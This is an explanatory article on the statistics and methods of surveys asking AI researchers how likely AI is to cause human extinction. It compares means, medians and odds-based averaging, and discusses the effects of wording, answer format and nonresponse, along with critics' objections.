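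Interest in the topic and high estimates can be strongly linked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The comparison is rough because the audience answered more than two years later, in a different format and with slightly different wording.

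The link between familiarity with safety research and high risk estimates is ambiguous in the same way. Reading about instrumental convergence might persuade people that AI is dangerous, but people who already think so are also more likely to read about it.

In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and compared their views before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts against the idea that a good argument quickly changes people's minds. It is weaker evidence about long reflection, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued after it, about 22 per text.

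Following the same researchers for several years would be more informative. Their estimates should rise after they start thinking more about the subject if reflection reveals the risk, and before then if worry prompts reflection.

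## Why the mean is about three times the median

On the general question in 2023, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The mean is higher because answers can be much further above 5% than below it.

The panel of 100 invented answers has the same mean and median as the real answers, so it can show how the gap arises. The median is 5%. The 38 answers below 5% lower the mean by 1.62 points, and the 47 answers above 5% raise it by 12.85 points. The mean is therefore 5 − 1.62 + 12.85, or 16.23%.

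### Whose answers make up the mean

The next table divides the panel into three groups and shows how much each adds to the mean.

| Answers | People | Sum of their answers | Points added to the mean | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 53 | 103 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 10% to 30% | 32 | 570 | 5.7 | 35% |
| 50% or more | 15 | 950 | 9.5 | 59% |
| All | 100 | 1,623 | 16.2 | 100% |

The three people who answer 90% add more than twice as much to the mean as the 53 people who answer 5% or less.

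The published figures show that the real answers are similarly lopsided. Half of the 1,321 respondents answered 5% or less, so that half adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The 5% of respondents with the highest answers gave 70% or more, so they add at least 3.5 points. These roughly 66 people therefore add more to the mean than the 660 with the lowest answers.

The mean can be this far above the median only if researchers' estimates vary widely. The answers from the language models that Kauk questioned varied much less, and their mean (10.2%) and median (10.0%) were almost the same.

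The mean is about three times the median on only some of the survey's questions.

| Question and year | Mean | Median | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2023 | 16.2% | 5% | 3.2 |
| 100-year, 2023 | 14.4% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Long-run impact, 2022 | 14% | 5% | 2.8 |
| Control, 2023 | 19.4% | 10% | 1.9 |
| General, 2024 | 18.3% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Long-run impact, 2023 | 9% | 5% | 1.8 |

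On the general question, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.8 between 2023 and 2024 even though the mean rose, because the median doubled from 5% to 10%. On the long-run question, the ratio fell by almost as much between 2022 and 2023, because the mean fell while the median stayed the same. A change in the ratio alone doesn't show whether researchers have become more or less worried.

### Four ways to get one number

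The mean and the median are the usual ways to combine the answers into a single number for the group. Two others are the trimmed mean and the geometric mean of odds.

A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of answers at each end. In the panel, the ten lowest answers are all zeros, so dropping them leaves the total at 1,623. Dropping the ten highest, which add up to 700, leaves 80 answers that total 923, for a trimmed mean of 11.5%. Dropping only five answers from each end gives 13.5%, and dropping 20 gives about 8.7%. Dropping all but the middle two gives the median, so a trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median.

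The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1/9, and 50% is the same as odds of 1. To combine *n* answers, multiply their odds and take the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds converts them to a probability. For answers of 10% and 50%, the product of the odds is 1/9, its square root is 1/3, and the combined probability is 25%, compared with an ordinary mean of 30%.

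An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one makes the whole product zero. The panel gave 16 such answers, and the result depends heavily on what we replace them with.

| Method | Result for the panel |
|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% |
| Mean without the top and bottom tenth | 11.5% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros left out | 10.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros counted as 0.1% | 5.0% |
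| Geometric mean of odds, zeros counted as 0.01% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros counted as one in a million | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros kept as zeros | 0% |

Each time the substitute for zero becomes ten times smaller, the pooled odds fall by about 31%, but the mean changes by less than 0.02 points across all three substitutes.

The real answers to the general question include both 0%, which has odds of zero, and at least one answer of 100%, which has infinite odds. The geometric mean of odds is therefore undefined unless both values are replaced.

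### The case for the mean

The mean is the probability someone should hold if they think one respondent is right but have no idea which. With 100 respondents, each answer then has a 1% chance of being right, and adding up 1% of each answer gives the mean.

This makes the mean suitable for decisions in which the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Suppose a government can buy a precaution that would prevent the catastrophe and is worth its price if the chance of catastrophe is above 8%. If the government trusts everyone in the panel equally, it should buy the precaution, because the mean is 16.2%. That would be true even if it counted the 85 people who answer 30% or less as answering 0%, because the other 15 alone add 9.5 points to the mean. If the government relied on the median of 5%, it would not buy the precaution.

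When exactly one of several events must happen, the means of experts' probabilities also add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the mean against the geometric mean of odds, gives an example with three experts and three such events. Each expert gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The mean for each event is one third, so the total is 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%.

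One commenter suggested rescaling the three numbers so that they add up to 100%. The essay's author objected that the probability of the first event would then rise just because someone had also asked about the other two.

Medians have the same flaw. Grace and colleagues report that on the 2023 survey's question about long-run impact, the medians among academics were 10% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 15% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 75%. The five means must add up to 100% because every respondent's answers do.

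Grace and colleagues used means for the survey's timing questions. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each year, and then averaged the curves. Their forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 means that the average probability reaches 50% in that year. Averaging the answers to the general question would give 16.2%, rather than the median of 5%.

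The weak point is the assumption that every respondent deserves equal trust. If we give the panel's 15 highest answers half as much weight as the rest, the mean falls to 12.4%. If we give them twice as much, it rises to 22.4%. People who have thought more about the subject tend to give somewhat higher answers, but we can't tell from the survey whether their answers deserve more weight.

### The case for the median

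The median represents a typical respondent's view better than the mean does. In the panel, 67 of the 100 people give an estimate below the mean of 16.2%, so describing 16.2% as what researchers think would overstate how concerned most of them are.

The median also protects against respondents' mistakes. On the timing questions in 2023, 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that AI has already reached a milestone can only rise or stay the same. Grace and colleagues excluded these answers. They had no similar check for the extinction questions, where almost any number between 0 and 100 could be someone's real opinion. Someone who means 5% but types 0.05 is recorded as answering 0.05%.

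Careless answers distort an average much more when the scale has no upper limit. Grace and colleagues entered answers of "never" as 100 million years. Among the 875 people who gave years for high-level machine intelligence, one such answer would add more than 100,000 years to the ordinary mean. The team therefore compared the 2022 and 2023 answers with Yuen's test, which uses trimmed means, and found that the expected date for a 50% chance had moved about 12.5 years closer.

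Answers to the extinction questions cannot exceed 100%, so it would take many careless answers to explain a mean of 16.2%. This weakens the case for trimming, which also removes sincere answers. In the panel, the ten highest answers make up 43% of the sum of all answers, and dropping them means treating the views of the most worried tenth of researchers as uninformative.

The median isn't always stable either, since a few changed answers can move it from 5% to 10%.

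### The case for the geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.0%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.3%. If the second expert has good evidence for such a low number, the combined estimate should reflect it.

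The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether we combine estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the experts who say 10% and 50% both see evidence that triples the odds. Their probabilities rise to 25% and 75%, which combine to 50%. Combining their original estimates first gives 25%, which also rises to 50% when we triple the odds. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. Updating first gives 50%, but averaging first gives 30%, which rises to 56%.

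Supporters of the mean have a good reply to this. The expert who said 50% thought the evidence was more likely to appear than the expert who said 10% did, so seeing it is a reason to trust the first expert more. If we adjust the weights accordingly, the mean is 56% in either order.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also questions whether extreme answers come from better evidence. Suppose two experts predict 20 coin flips. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's number is less extreme, but it is more surprising and needs special knowledge. Similarly, a researcher who puts extinction at one in a million may have studied the question closely or may just be assuming that nothing so unusual will happen.

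Two examples from the replies show that the best way to average a set of estimates can't be chosen from the numbers alone. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth.

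In the other example, the same ten numbers are estimates of the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people base their estimates on how rarely a sequence of that length would occur by chance. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The tenth person is right, so the mean is too low, but it is far closer to the right answer than the geometric mean of odds is.

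Researchers' disagreement about extinction from AI is partly about which example is the better comparison. Those who give very low estimates may think the worried researchers have misjudged a small chance, as people do with lotteries, while the worried researchers may think they have noticed something specific about AI that the others have missed.

### The record on questions with known answers

Forecasters can test these methods on questions whose answers are now known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

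In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts, using 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than either the mean or the median. The score improved further with extremizing, which moves the forecast away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

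Extremizing makes sense because several people can know more together than any of them knows alone. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end up at 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should be at 10%, lower than either expert. But if both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, someone with both pieces of evidence should be at 50%. The right combined estimate therefore depends on where the experts started, which their final estimates don't show.

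Commenters on the essay also cited results from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The table below compares the methods on 899 yes-or-no questions from the site. In the last column, newer forecasts count for more than older ones.

| Method | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, newer forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
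| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Answering 36% every time | 0.230 | – |

The last row uses the share of questions whose answer turned out to be yes. The geometric mean of odds performs best in both columns, but it beats the mean by at most 0.008. Giving more weight to newer forecasts improves every method by more than that.

Much of the lead also disappears after extremizing. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112 when each method used the extremizing power that worked best for it in hindsight and newer forecasts got more weight. This suggests that the geometric mean of odds did better mainly because it tends to give more confident forecasts, and these forecasters as a group had been too cautious.

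### Do these results apply to extinction?

The Metaculus forecasts ran from 1% to 99%, so nobody could enter the zeros that cause problems in the survey. Counting the panel's zeros as 1% gives a geometric mean of odds of 7.1%, higher than with any of the smaller substitutes. On ordinary questions, where all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than 3 percentage points, but on the panel they can differ by more than 14.

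The people and their incentives also differ. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the site scores those forecasts for accuracy. The AI researchers each answered once, in a short questionnaire, and will probably never find out how accurate they were. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They note that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate in other settings, but they leave open how informative the average is here.

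Extremizing, which raises the pooled odds to a power, transfers especially badly. In Satopää and colleagues' data, the best power was between about 1.2 and 3.9. If we count the panel's zeros as 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 5.0%. Applying powers from that range lowers it to anywhere between 3.2% and about one in 100,000.

These adjustments also assume a starting point of 50%. If researchers started from 1% instead, extremizing should move the estimate up, away from 1%. With a power of 1.55, which worked best for the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus, the panel's estimate becomes about 1% if the starting point is 50% and about 12% if it is 1%. Past questions provide a reasonable starting point on Metaculus, but there is no record of earlier AI catastrophes to provide one here.

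We also can't learn much from future events about which method is best. The general question has no time limit, so it can't be settled as no while humanity still has a future. The 100-year question could be, but one result would be weak evidence. The chance of a no is 95% under the 5% estimate and 83.8% under the 16.2% estimate, so a no would favour the 5% estimate by a factor of only 1.13. It would take 19 independent questions like this, all with the answer no, to favour it by a factor of ten.

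The record on resolved questions is therefore a good reason to use the geometric mean of odds for ordinary forecasts, but a poor reason to use it on this survey, where the result depends on what the analyst substitutes for the zeros. The mean is better for weighing expected losses, as long as it seems reasonable to trust all respondents equally, while the median is better for describing a typical researcher.

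### What to ask for when given one number

Someone who reads that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, or at 16%, should ask whether the number is a median or a mean, and then ask for the other one. Together, the two give a good idea of what the more worried half of the group thinks. The average answer in that half must be between these limits:

2 × mean − median ≤ average of the upper half ≤ 2 × mean

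For the general question in 2023, the mean answer among the more worried half was between 27.4% and 32.4%, while the less worried half answered 5% or less. In 2024, the overall mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, which puts the more worried half's mean between 26.6% and 36.6%. The two ranges overlap, so the more worried half may not have become more worried, even though the median doubled.

A geometric mean of odds also depends on how many people answered 0% or 100% and what values the analyst substituted for those answers.

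## How wording, answer format and participation change the shape

Because AI Impacts assigned the three extinction questions at random, a comparison of the 2023 answers shows how much the wording matters.

| Question | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 1.0 points |
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 0.6 points |
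| 100-year | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 0.9 points |

### A higher answer to a narrower question

The control question describes a narrower event than the general question, but its mean is 3.2 percentage points higher. The standard error of that gap is about 1.2 points, so chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The gap in means is stronger evidence of a wording effect than the gap in the shares of answers at or above 10%, which is less than twice its standard error.

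The two averages are inconsistent, because part of a risk can't be larger than the whole. But individual respondents didn't necessarily make this mistake, since each answered only one of the questions. Someone who answered 20% to the control question might have answered 15% to the general one. If they had seen both questions side by side, they might well have noticed the contradiction and changed a number.

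Most of the gap probably comes from the higher answers. In the control group, about 4 more people in every hundred answered 10% or higher. If those four had moved from 5% to 10%, the mean would have risen by only 0.2 points.

One possible reason is that a named cause makes an event easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance of a deadly flood somewhere in North America, and another group the chance of an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood would also count as a flood in North America.

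Respondents may also have misread the control question, which asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe. A hurried reader could take the inability for granted and estimate only how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The correct answer is 20%, but a researcher who misread the question this way would answer 50%.

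The 100-year question has a lower mean than the general question, as it should. The difference is only 1.8 points, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in eleven. Taken at face value, the two means imply that nearly nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century.

Wording explains very little of the overall spread. Across all 2,637 answers, differences between the three group means account for about 0.6% of the variance, and the rest is variation among people who read the same wording. So the long upper tail and the cluster near zero don't come from the phrasing of any one version, though the three versions share most of their text and could share a bias.

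Wording matters far more for forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Answer format also affected the forecasts for tasks. Respondents asked to name a year for each given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for each given year put it 34 years away.

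### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The long-run impact question has the same median as the general question, 5%, but its mean in 2023 was lower, at 9%. Almost everyone who answered the general question had also answered this one, so differences in who responded can't explain the gap.

The two sets of answers differ mainly in the share of high estimates. On the long-run question, about 10% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more. On the general question, the corresponding share is 24%, estimated from a curve fitted to the answers.

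The format could cause this, because respondents to the long-run question must also give probabilities for four other outcomes, and all five must add up to 100%. Suppose someone's first impressions are 60% for extremely bad, 20% each for on balance bad, neutral and on balance good, and 10% for extremely good. These add up to 130%, so the respondent has to lower at least one of them. If they scale all five down in proportion, the 60% becomes 46%.

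Another respondent's first impressions might also add up to 130% but include only 5% for extremely bad. Scaling turns this into 3.8%, which the respondent will probably round back to 5%. The same adjustment therefore removes 14 points from the high answer and nothing from the low one, so the mean falls and the median stays the same. However, scaling alone would have to be drastic to explain the whole gap, since reducing a mean of 16.2% to 9% requires first impressions that add up to about 180%.

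People who divide a total among several boxes also tend to start from an even split and adjust from there. An even split among five outcomes is 20% each, so this habit would pull the mean up from 16.2% and can't be the explanation here.

In the invented panel, if only the 22 people who answer 30% or more lowered their answers to 20%, the mean would drop from 16.2% to 9.0% and the median would stay at 5%. The share answering 10% or more would also stay at 47%, but on the real long-run question it was 38%, so some of the answers nearer the middle must be lower too.

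The rival explanation is that the two questions cover different outcomes and different AI systems. The general question includes permanent and severe disempowerment, which a respondent could reasonably rate as "on balance bad". Someone who expects machines to take over and treat people well might even call it good. The general question also covers AI systems of any kind, including ones that fall short of high-level machine intelligence but could still help someone make a dangerous virus.

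Other differences in content should instead raise estimates on the long-run question. Its "extremely bad" category can include disasters that leave humanity alive and in charge. Respondents also have to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should raise the estimates of anyone who thinks the danger comes from such machines.

Grace and colleagues consider the answers to the two kinds of question similar, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or something like it. The medians fit this interpretation better than the means do.

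Answer format and question content can't fully explain the differences between estimates, because the long-run question used the same five boxes in 2022, when its mean was 14%, as it did later, when its mean was 9%. The 2022 drop-outs can't fully explain that fall either. If all 179 people who didn't answer this question that year had put zero on "extremely bad", the 2022 mean would still have been 10.6%.

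A cleaner test would keep the event fixed and vary only the format. AI Impacts could ask a random half of respondents the general question as it stands, and give the other half a list of five outcomes, including "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Varying the question order would also help, because the long-run question currently comes first and some respondents may just repeat their earlier figure, which would hide part of the difference.

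### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of answer format comes from outside ESPAI. In 2023 Karger and colleagues, who had run the 2022 forecasting tournament, reported an experiment on college-educated members of the public. According to Grace, some participants first saw examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in a different way. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

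The low estimates came after the examples and the "1 in X" form were introduced together, and either could have contributed. An example like lightning gives people a sense of scale, but it may also suggest how small an answer the researchers expect. The form matters because 1% feels like the bottom of a percentage scale, and few people are comfortable typing 0.00001% to mean "one in ten million".

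Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might show a similar effect, though their expertise and quantitative training may make it smaller. Grace knows of only this one experiment that has found the effect. She also points out that the lower numbers aren't necessarily better. A person who has just read about lightning may be thinking more clearly about small probabilities, or may just be giving a similarly small number.

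She argues that researchers who have thought more about the subject have probably come across such comparisons already, and they don't give lower answers. But people who decided early that the risk is tiny may be missing from that group.

If researchers did react like the public, the lowest estimates would change most. Someone who typed 1% or 5% for lack of a smaller number might instead write "1 in a million". Someone who believes the chance is 50% could simply write "1 in 2", and the lightning comparison has no obvious bearing on that estimate. The median could therefore fall almost to zero, but the mean answer to the general question would barely change because the lower half of the answers contributes so little to it. Even if all of those answers became negligible, the mean would still be at least 13.7%.

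AI Impacts could test whether the examples change answers to the "1 in X" form by giving it to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents, half with the examples and half without.

### Who replies

Most invited researchers don't take part. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2023 rate leaves out addresses that didn't work. Counting them lowers it to 14%, slightly closer to the 2024 rate.

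These rates are not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. They also mention a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was similar in size to the 2023 round and had a response rate of 4%.

A low response rate does damage only if the people who reply differ from those who don't:

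error in the mean = (1 − response rate) × (mean of those who reply − mean of those who don't)

Suppose the researchers who did not respond to the 2023 invitation would have averaged 10% on the general question, compared with 16.2% for those who did. With a 15% response rate, the mean for everyone invited would be 10.9%, so the survey's mean would be 5.3 points too high (0.85 × 6.2). If only 10% had responded, with the same two averages, it would be 5.6 points too high. The fall in the response rate therefore matters little in itself compared with what the nonrespondents think, which is unknown.

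AI Impacts tries to keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they reply to its surveys. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It sent an announcement beforehand and several reminders afterwards. It also tested payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone. Payment should help because it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject.

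The disguise is imperfect, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which had been widely reported. Grace doubts that this matters much. In 2022 she tried different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.

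When a survey invites groups with a known outlook, response rates can reflect the differences between them, as they did in a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the survey, which invited four groups. These included participants of conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were committed to the idea that the field should return to that goal, and members of a Greek professional association for AI.

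### Checks for bias

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps in response rates give no reason to think the headline figures are much too high, since answers varied little by sector or seniority and women were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia had a higher median estimate, so if anything their low response rate made the results less pessimistic.

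Earlier surveys of the same conferences made similar checks. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared respondents with 399 authors who hadn't replied and ruled out a large bias from the characteristics it measured. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, found that respondents were less cited and more often academics than non-respondents, but found no sign of a worrying bias.

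None of these comparisons can show whether respondents and non-respondents differ in their views on extinction risk, because the non-respondents' views are unknown. Two researchers of the same age, sex, country and citation count may disagree completely about the risk, and that difference may be why one replies and the other doesn't.

Grace offers indirect but good evidence that the median wasn't raised by concerned people being more likely to take part. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of very advanced AI are unlikely to have joined because of a strong concern about it, and their median was also 5%. The upper tail could still be affected. If the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject gave the highest answers, they could make up the entire top 5% of answers.

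She also argues that if questions about extinction had led many researchers to refuse the survey, many others would have quit when they reached those questions, but very few did. This argument is weaker than it seems, because anyone who got that far could earn $50 by finishing the survey, which would take only a few more minutes.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If they all left because of that mention and would all have answered less than 10%, the share at or above 10% on the general question would drop from 47% to about 40%.

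In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they weren't taking part in its survey. Of the nearly 20,000 people invited, only 12 used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. The survey is probably missing low estimates from researchers who decline for this reason.

### Zeros, middle and tail

The next table uses the invented panel to show how different patterns of participation would distort the results. The top row shows the responses the survey recorded. Each other row gives the true distribution among everyone invited if the group in the first column had been more or less likely to reply than their colleagues.

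| Who was more or less likely to reply | Answer 0% | Median | At least 10% | At least 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16% | 5% | 47% | 15% | 16.2% |
| Those at 10% or more, twice as likely | 21% | 5% | 31% | 10% | 11.3% |
| Those at 10% or more, three times as likely | 23% | 2% | 23% | 7% | 8.9% |
| Those at 10% or more, half as likely | 11% | 10% | 64% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Those at 0% or at 50% or more, twice as likely | 9% | 5% | 47% | 9% | 13.6% |

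If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, the median would stay about the same, but the share of estimates at or above 10% would be much too high. A twofold difference would be larger than any demographic difference Grace and colleagues measured, but it is still possible.

The effect in the last row is the hardest to detect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* raises the concern that researchers with strong views may be more likely to fill out a survey. Strong views can be dismissive as well as fearful, so this would inflate the shares of answers both at zero and in the upper tail, and make researchers look more divided than they are. The median and the share at or above 10%, the two statistics that AI Impacts reports most often, would not reveal this.

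A change in who responds can also look like a change in opinion. Between 2023 and 2024, the combined share of respondents who gave an estimate of at least 10% rose from 46.5% to 51%, while the response rate fell. If worried researchers had become about 20% more likely to reply relative to the others, that alone could explain the whole rise. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the survey became better known with each round, and more recipients could guess what it asked.

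### Researchers who were never on the list

Payment and reminders can only affect people who are invited. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have been publishing less at the six venues. According to Portfolio, the organisers think this probably left researchers at these companies under-represented in 2024.

We don't know whether leaving out researchers who don't publish raises or lowers the estimates. People who work on the most capable systems may have seen things that alarm them, or they may have taken the job because they weren't alarmed. Industry and academia had similar medians in 2023, but the industry median comes only from researchers who publish. The effect on the mean is probably modest. If the missing researchers made up a tenth of the field and averaged 30%, the 2024 mean on the general question would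 rise from 18.3% to 19.5%. If they averaged 5%, it would fall to 17.0%.

Another missing group is authors from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics, whom AI Impacts doesn't invite. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out their absence when Scientific American interviewed her about the 2023 round for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics of the focus on extinction often argue that it draws attention away from harms such as discrimination. If researchers at FAccT and AIES share that view, including them would probably add answers at or near zero.

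Mitchell ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for extra work. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior or keen to be heard. The citation figures support her suspicion about seniority, but the senior researchers who did reply gave much the same answers as everyone else.

### Objections to asking at all

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything.

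The long-run question includes that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't. The long-run question has the lowest mean of the four, whereas we would expect it to have the highest if the assumption pushed people towards alarming answers. Dietterich's broader complaint is that asking about extinction makes it seem like a serious possibility. This is harder to test because nobody can measure an opinion about extinction without mentioning it. Grace notes that AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey had mentioned extinction, even as an example.

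Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, what the AI systems could do or when they would exist. The control question does include a cause, though a very general one, and respondents rated it as more likely. A detailed scenario might therefore produce higher estimates than a vague one, even though adding detail makes an event less probable. Van Erven's criticism still matters for interpreting the answers, because two people who both answer 10% may be picturing different disasters.

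He also fears that vague talk of extinction distracts from urgent existing problems. Grace replied that the various concerns add up to a general case for caution, and that at least one survey should find out whether researchers worry about extinction.

Some critics point to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI are uncomfortable with its influence on the field's agenda. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the results to please funders. This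 argument only addresses motives, so it can't rule out an unintended influence on which questions seem worth asking. Sceptics can at least check the calculations, because the data are open.

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer. The median time for the whole questionnaire was 16 minutes, which leaves little time for that. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough, but she thinks governments have to rely on guesses when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She thinks the right response to the results is often to study the risks more thoroughly, which Dietterich wants someone to fund.
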